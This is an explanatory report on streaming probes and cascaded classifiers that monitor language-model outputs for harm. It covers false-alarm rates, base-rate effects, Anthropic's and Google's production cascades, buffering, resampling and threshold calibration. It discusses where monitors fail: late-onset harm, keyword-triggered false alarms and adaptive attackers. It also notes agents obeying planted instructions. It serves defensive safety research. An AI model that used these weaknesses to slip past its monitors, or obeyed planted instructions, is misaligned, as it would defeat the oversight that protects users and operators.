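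Evidence that a probe can forecast harm from the opening doesn't show that it can detect harm that begins later. The probe may be relying on signals of the request and the decision to comply, which help little when an acceptable answer drifts into a harmful one. HaloGuard's averaged model, for example, has a good overall F1 but poor recall on late harm. Anyone who claims high accuracy at k = 10 should report recall separately for responses whose harm begins after token 10.

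## How should a monitoring system use an early score?

A monitor that scores every token can catch harm that begins late in a response, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. When harm is rare, most alarms are false, so a service can't simply cut the model off whenever an early score crosses a threshold.

### How false alarms add up

Let p be the probability that the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token. If these errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens would be

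1 − (1 − p)^n

If a probe has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each token, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% over 10 tokens and 39% over 500. On this calculation, a monitor that stops reading after 10 tokens has a large advantage.

But the errors aren't independent. Neighbouring hidden states depend on almost the same text, so a probe may wrongly flag many tokens in a row in a harmless passage about toxins and none in a cake recipe. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 500-token response contains 0.5 wrongly flagged tokens on average. If these errors come in runs of 25 tokens, only about one response in 50 has a false alarm.

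*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the false-alarm rate per response that hold however the errors on different tokens are related. If each of a response's n tokens has the same error rate p, the false-alarm rate is at least p and at most n·p, capped at 100%. For p = 0.1% and n = 500, it is between 0.1% and 50%. A developer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole responses, because it can't be worked out from the error rate per token alone.

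For an agent, even a whole response may be too small a unit for measuring false alarms, because one false alarm can interrupt the entire task. Gao calculates that if each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged responses, or about 8%, are harmful.

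The table gives the share of alarms that are right for other rates, still assuming that the monitor catches 90% of the harm.

| Harmful responses | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Probes that read only the opening do far worse than this. In the test sets where ForeSight's verdicts could be recovered, after one token it caught 60% of harmful responses and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. If 1 response in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would mean about 140 false alarms for every correct one. Ordinary traffic contains fewer sensitive prompts than the benchmarks, so the real ratio should be lower, but it would have to fall more than a hundredfold for most alarms to be correct.

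A probe's score must be corrected for how common harm is in the monitored traffic before anyone treats it as a probability. If half of the training examples were harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. In traffic where the odds of harm are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

### Training a probe to wait for more context

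Cunningham and colleagues designed the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* around the fact that one false alarm can block everything that follows. In training, they compare each 16-token average of the raw scores (the values before the sigmoid function), written z̄_t, with the label of the whole exchange, but give the positions very different weights:

L = Σ_t w_t·BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

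BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Because the weights grow exponentially with the score, positions that look harmless get very little weight.

In a harmful exchange where 100 positions average −4 and the next 20 average +4, the first 100 together get 0.2% of the weight. Although the exchange is labeled harmful, training barely raises their scores, so the probe can keep scoring an innocent prefix as harmless until more context arrives. In a harmless exchange where one position averages +4 and 119 average −4, that one position gets 96% of the weight, so training penalizes the false alarm almost as heavily as if the exchange contained no other positions.

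Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. They set each threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let the most attacks through without averaging or weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. With all layers as input, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. But the test counts an attack as blocked if the alarm comes at any point during the response, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how much harmful text the model had written before the alarm.

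Averaging delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to +4 when harm begins, the 16-token average reaches zero after 8 tokens and +2 (a score of 0.88) after 12. Detection takes longer if the jump is smaller or the threshold is stricter.

The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because it stores only one number between tokens. The average's delay depends on the newest token's weight. For the same jump, the average reaches zero after one token if the weight is 0.5, and after seven if it is 0.1.

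The monitor can fire before the response reaches 16 tokens, because the average runs over the whole exchange. At the first response token, 15 of the 16 scores in the window come from the end of the prompt and the markers after it, so an alarm at that point mostly reflects the prompt.

### Alarms that react to keywords

Smoothing doesn't remove false alarms on harmless text full of alarming vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) found that streaming probes often flag benign biology questions because a few technical terms get very high scores. The Anthropic probe's training data already included many harmless questions from fields like biology, so the researchers attribute the false alarms to the training objective, which lets a few positions dominate the classification.

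They keep the 16-token windows but train on the average score of the top eight, so that one suspicious window can't decide the outcome alone. They also penalise uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless exchanges, to flatten isolated spikes. They don't apply this penalty to harmful exchanges, where evidence may be scattered, for example between the request and a later part of the answer.

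The improvement over a strong streaming probe is largest at the low false-alarm rates where a service would operate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than the older one, although AUROC rose only from 97.4% to about 98.2%.

The new probe may not need evidence from several parts of the response. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 windows and can account for all eight of the top-scoring windows that the probe averages. In a test on chemical weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the top eight windows raised the main score from 78.9 to 81.0, and the penalty raised it to 81.7. Repeated runs varied by nearly 3 points, so neither gain is convincing on this model alone, although the scores also rose on Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

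He and colleagues report that the probe still performs poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms. A real discussion among toxicologists can keep the score high for many windows in a row, so no rule that requires sustained evidence will filter it out.

Their version is also slower because, in use, it smooths the 16-token averages a second time, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest average. After the jump from −4 to +4, the result wouldn't reach zero until the sixteenth token.

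### Layer, aggregation and frequency

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) reduce the design of a streaming probe to four settings: which layer to read, how to combine the token scores, how often to compute them and where to set the threshold. Their probe reads one middle layer, takes less than a millisecond per token to check and reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions. They describe it as a substitute optimised for speed rather than accuracy. A probe that imitates a guard model will presumably copy some of its mistakes too.

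The evidence favours reading more than one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that more attacks succeeded as their probe read fewer layers. Within each layer, an attention step and a small neural network (an MLP) each add to the running hidden state, which is what most probes read. When He and colleagues read the MLP's own output instead, detection of chemical-weapons requests on Llama-3.1-8B improved by 12%, measured by a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

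Skipping tokens makes little difference with a linear probe. The probe takes so little computation that skipping saves almost none, and because neighbouring scores are correlated, it prevents few false alarms. Scoring every tenth token, as Alibaba did for *PGuard*'s F1 figures, delays an alarm by 4.5 tokens on average and by 9 at most. Skipping makes more sense for a guard model, which needs much more computation for each check.

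The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. It has to be strict if an alarm ends the response, but it can be much looser if an alarm only leads to a closer look.

### Sending alarms to a stronger classifier

Anthropic's system takes the looser option. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and an alarm sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

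z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The system refuses only if the combined score from the probe and the text classifier is high enough. The probe's score is included because the probe and the classifier make different errors. In tests on recorded attacks, the two together performed better than either one alone.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the closer check cleared about 99% of those exchanges, so the full system would have refused only 0.05% of traffic. Refusing at every probe alarm would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

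The table compares four versions. The "exchange" classifiers read the response together with the prompt, while the oldest system checks them separately. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
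| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the cascade's compute about eightfold, to about one-fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. The refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% for the cascade without a probe to 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% published for the first version. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all refused traffic, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower.

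It is also uncertain whether the probe makes the system more robust, although its savings are well established. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate they found vulnerabilities in the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time.

If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the stronger classifier flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 90%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough that it also escalates thousands of harmless exchanges. A streaming probe has some room for error, since it can still flag an exchange at token 200 after passing it at token 10.

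Google uses a different rule. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They read only the prompt, so they are monitors at k = 0. Their cascade has two thresholds:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt.
- At or above the upper threshold, it flags the prompt on the probe's score alone.
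- In between, it asks a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the prompt.

The language model therefore runs only on prompts whose probe scores fall between the two thresholds. When the probe deferred to it on 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. In another configuration, the cascade beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which means sending Gemini about 2% of prompts if cost is proportional to the number of prompts. Letting the probe flag prompts on its own is risky when harm is rare, so the upper threshold has to be extreme. The language model doesn't review these prompts, so it can't correct the probe's confident mistakes.

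The main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues was long prompts. Probes trained on short ones did badly on them, and training on long ones cost over ten times as much for similar results. They developed a probe called MultiMax, which learns several scorers, takes the highest value of each over all tokens, and adds these up:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the processed hidden state at token j and v_h holds the weights of scorer h. Taking the maximum keeps surrounding harmless text from diluting the score of a dangerous passage. But a maximum can never fall as more text arrives, so long harmless prompts have more chances to reach the threshold. The researchers tested for these false positives on long prompts from ordinary traffic.

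Their work informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What to do after an alarm

A false alarm can leave the user without an answer or not affect them at all, depending on how the system responds to it. The table lists five responses, from the least to the most disruptive.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Certainty needed |
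|---|---|---|
| Log the response | Storage, loss of privacy and perhaps a reviewer's time | Very little, unless people read every entry |
| Hold back text | A fraction of a second | None, if the service does it for every response |
| Escalate | One run of a stronger classifier | Little: 1% may be enough |
| Resample | A short wait and a different answer | Moderate |
| Stop | The user loses the answer | High, unless the possible harm is extreme |

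**Logging** can reveal an account that repeatedly sets off alarms, but it doesn't protect anyone from the response being logged. With the rates from the earlier example, a service that produces a million responses a day would log about 10,900 alarms. If people reviewed each one for two minutes, that would take about 363 hours a day. Gao also recommends restricting access to such logs and keeping as little data as possible.

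**Holding text back** gives the monitor time to check it before the user sees it. At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer delays the start of a response by 0.4 seconds, and a 100-token buffer delays it by 2 seconds. If the service holds back only the first 20 tokens and then streams normally, it protects the user only from harm in the opening. A rolling buffer, which always keeps the latest 20 tokens hidden, also protects against harm that starts later. It adds no further delay, because the service can release the remaining tokens as soon as the response ends and passes the final check.

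With a rolling buffer, an alarm can come after the harm begins, as long as the harmful tokens are still in the buffer. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured median delays of 5 to 7 tokens at a 5% limit on false alarms and 8 to 17 tokens at a 1% limit. A 20-token buffer would therefore have withheld the start of the unsafe sentence in more than half of the responses their monitors flagged.

If the alarm goes to a stronger classifier, the buffer also has to cover the time this classifier takes:

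k ≥ d + v·T

Here d is the probe's delay in tokens, v is the generation speed in tokens per second and T is the classifier's running time in seconds. Suppose the probe takes 16 tokens to react and the model writes 50 tokens per second. A check that takes 36 milliseconds, like SentGuard's, needs a buffer of 18 tokens. One that takes half a second needs 41, which delays the start of the response by 0.8 seconds. A service could avoid most of that delay by using a long buffer only when a probe has already flagged the prompt. This may be the best use of a score at k = 0, since a false alarm delays the response by less than a second.

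Escalating an exchange to a stronger classifier is worthwhile even when the probe's alarm is very unlikely to be right. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so if 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, at most 2% of its alarms could have been correct. The system still used a small fraction of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything.

**Resampling** means throwing away the opening and drawing a new one. It only works if the user hasn't read the old opening, so the service needs a buffer. For example, a prompt might lead to a harmful response three times in ten, and a monitor might catch 90% of harmful responses and flag 1% of harmless ones. If the service stops at the first alarm, the user gets a harmful response 3% of the time and no answer 28% of the time. If it redraws until a response passes, the user always gets an answer, but it is harmful 4.1% of the time.

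That comparison assumes the monitor misses harmful responses at random. If it always misses the same kind, such as harmful answers that open with a disclaimer, resampling selects for those answers. Resampling also helps little when almost every response to a prompt is harmful. The system could prevent the worst of these problems by refusing after a set number of attempts.

**Stopping** makes sense if the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected cost of a wrong interruption. With p for the probability that the response is harmful, the rule is

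p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm)

C_stop measures how bad it is to cut off a harmless response, and C_harm measures how bad it is to let a harmful one through. If letting a harmful response through is 99 times as bad, the service should stop at any probability of harm above 1%. The earlier example had 999 false alarms for 90 correct ones, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if letting a harmful response through is at least 11 times as bad as cutting off a harmless one. That ratio is easy to defend for nerve agents but hard to defend for rude language, so a single threshold for all kinds of harm is unlikely to be right.

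Some monitors are trained specifically to stop a response. *PlugGuard* uses a training loss that keeps its risk scores consistent with a strict rule of stopping once harm appears. It adds less than half a millisecond per token, which is less than 2.5% of the time between tokens at 50 tokens per second.

An early alarm alone rarely justifies stopping a response, because the first few tokens leave too much uncertainty. The service can instead lengthen the buffer or examine the response more closely, then decide whether to stop once the model has written more.

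### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

After choosing an action, a developer can set a limit on false alarms and look for the threshold that meets it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a monitor that checks a response many times. As in PREWARN (De Negri and colleagues), the limit applies to whole responses, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how errors at different tokens are related.

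The method takes n harmless responses and finds the loosest threshold that satisfies

n/(n+1)·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where R is the share of those responses that would trigger an alarm and ε is the limit. With 1,000 responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold may produce at most 9 false alarms, not 10. The small correction ensures that the rate on new responses stays within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, but catches less harm and typically needs more data.

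Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with e-valuator, a more elaborate method that trains a separate model for each step and accumulates statistical evidence. The single threshold raised alarms earlier, and on some data it caught as many failures. It caught nearly all harmful responses on FineHarm, using scores from Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor. When Llama Guard scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, every method caught less than 80% of the harmful responses. Calibration controls how often a monitor flags harmless responses, but it doesn't make the underlying score better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

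A developer can limit missed harm instead. The method is nearly the same, but the developer uses harmful responses and picks the strictest threshold that still catches enough of them. The false-alarm rate then depends on the quality of the scores, and it may be too high for any action except escalating or logging.

A single threshold for every token is a poor fit for early scores. If scores are less reliable in the first few tokens, a threshold strict enough for those tokens is needlessly strict for the rest. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. For early detection, this would mean requiring very strong evidence at token 1 and less at token 50.

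Gao works out how much data a guarantee needs. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below α, a developer needs at least

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. This gives 59 examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 6,000 for the 0.05% at which Anthropic's system refuses traffic. At the minimum, the threshold has to sit at the highest score in the set, so the monitor can't flag a single one of these examples. Two hundred tokens from the same response, or ten attempts at the same task, count as one example.

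Gao then applied this procedure to several monitors. The monitors in the first two rows of the table combine a probe with information from the text, and the others use a probe alone. "Limit" is the intended cap on false alarms.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
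| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction (last token) | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction (average over tokens) | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The probe in the last row had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. The AUROC is for single attempts, while the row's other figures treat ten attempts at a task as one case.

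The causes differ from row to row. For high-stakes prompts, only 69 harmless examples were available, so the 5% threshold had to be set at their highest score. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, and more data might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more. For the agents, the 10% threshold produced almost twice the intended false alarms. There would be only about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, so they probably differed. On a fourth task, predicting failures in web browsing, there were only 23 independent harmless examples, and the procedure set no threshold. That is better than reporting zero false alarms from a monitor that can't raise an alarm at all.

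Developers can also train directly for low false-alarm rates. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao changed the training objective to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the share of refusals caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse, so the approach isn't reliable yet.

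A threshold that meets its false-alarm limit overall can still produce far more false alarms for some users. In the agent tests, a monitor that read only text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. There were only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so these rates are imprecise. But the keyword problem makes the same pattern likely for harmful content. A service that refuses 0.05% of all traffic could be refusing a much larger share of requests from toxicologists and security researchers.
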